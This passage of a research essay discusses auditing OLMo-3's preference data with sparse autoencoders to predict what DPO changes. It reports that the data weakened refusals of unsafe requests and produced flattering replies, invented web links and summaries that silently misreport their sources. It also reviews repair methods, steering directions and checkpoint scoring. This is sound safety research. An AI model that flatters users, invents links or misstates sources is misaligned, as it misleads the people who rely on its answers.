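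The best evidence that this can work comes from Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*. They examined Dolci, the preference data for OLMo-3, before using it for training:

1. A sparse autoencoder converts the preferred and rejected answers into features, and software groups related features together.
2. For each group, the software measures whether its features are more active in the preferred answers or in the rejected ones.
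3. Groups that are more active in the preferred answers should become more common in the model's own output after DPO.

The researchers then ran DPO and compared the model's output before and after. Their predictions for features across the whole dataset accounted for 90% of the variation in the changes, and those for particular kinds of prompt accounted for 58%. In the audit, they also found examples that taught models to comply with unsafe requests, and they confirmed in tests that DPO had weakened refusals. OLMo-3 was trained on the same preference data and became less faithful to documents on safety topics, which is further reason to doubt that stricter safety training explains the whole gap.

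Repairing what the audit found was harder. One method subtracts a penalty from the training reward:

r′ = r − λs

Here r is the original reward, s measures how strongly an answer shows the unwanted behaviour, and λ sets the size of the penalty. This penalty restored refusals fairly well. But Bhalla and colleagues also tried to remove four behaviours tied to particular prompts, such as flattering replies to speculative physics. Using the best method for each, they reliably reduced only one in statistical terms, the invention of web links on sensitive subjects. Misreporting a source may be similarly hard to remove, since it is also tied to particular kinds of prompt.

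Another possible check is to compare internal directions across training stages. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) followed directions for character traits through OLMo-3's training. Directions from early in pretraining still steered the finished model, and traits were suppressed mainly during DPO, the stage where the FaithGap grew most.

Nobody seems to have carried out such an audit for misreported sources. Bhalla and colleagues tested refusals, style and flattery, and Pandere and colleagues tested one-word answers. Zahraei and colleagues found a relevant direction, but only in one finished model, Gemma-3-27B. They subtracted the model's activations on confirming documents from those on the matching opposing documents, and a single direction accounted for 75.6% of the variation in the differences. In a hand-picked set of 30 summaries, removing this direction corrected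 11 of the 12 unfaithful ones and made one of the 18 faithful ones unfaithful. The success rate was lower, 4 of 6, when a model rather than a keyword search judged the results. Steering along a related direction raised faithfulness from 76% to 93% on 100 documents, but the effect collapsed at about twice the best strength.

That direction separates documents that agree with the model's memory from those that don't, which is different from predicting that a summary will be wrong. It also seems to reflect writing style, with words like "according" at one end and "despite" at the other. The researchers didn't track it across training stages.

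Their closest approach to an audit used output probabilities. They sampled 128 summaries of each document from the finished OLMo-3 7B and scored every summary y of document x with each earlier checkpoint:

score = [log P(y | x) − log P(y)] / length of y

The score measures how much the document raises the probability of the summary. On safety topics, the checkpoints' preference for faithful summaries fell at the DPO stage and recovered only partly, but they still favoured the faithful summary more than half the time. Comparing checkpoints this way identifies the stage where the preference fell, but only after the training has happened.

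A developer can learn nearly as much as an internal audit would show by running FaithConflict on each checkpoint, which requires no access to activations. The audit would be worth the extra work if it gave a warning before the training run. To test this directly, a developer could apply Bhalla and colleagues' method to Tulu-3's preference data, predict how often the model will silently reverse its sources after DPO, and then train the model and count the reversals.
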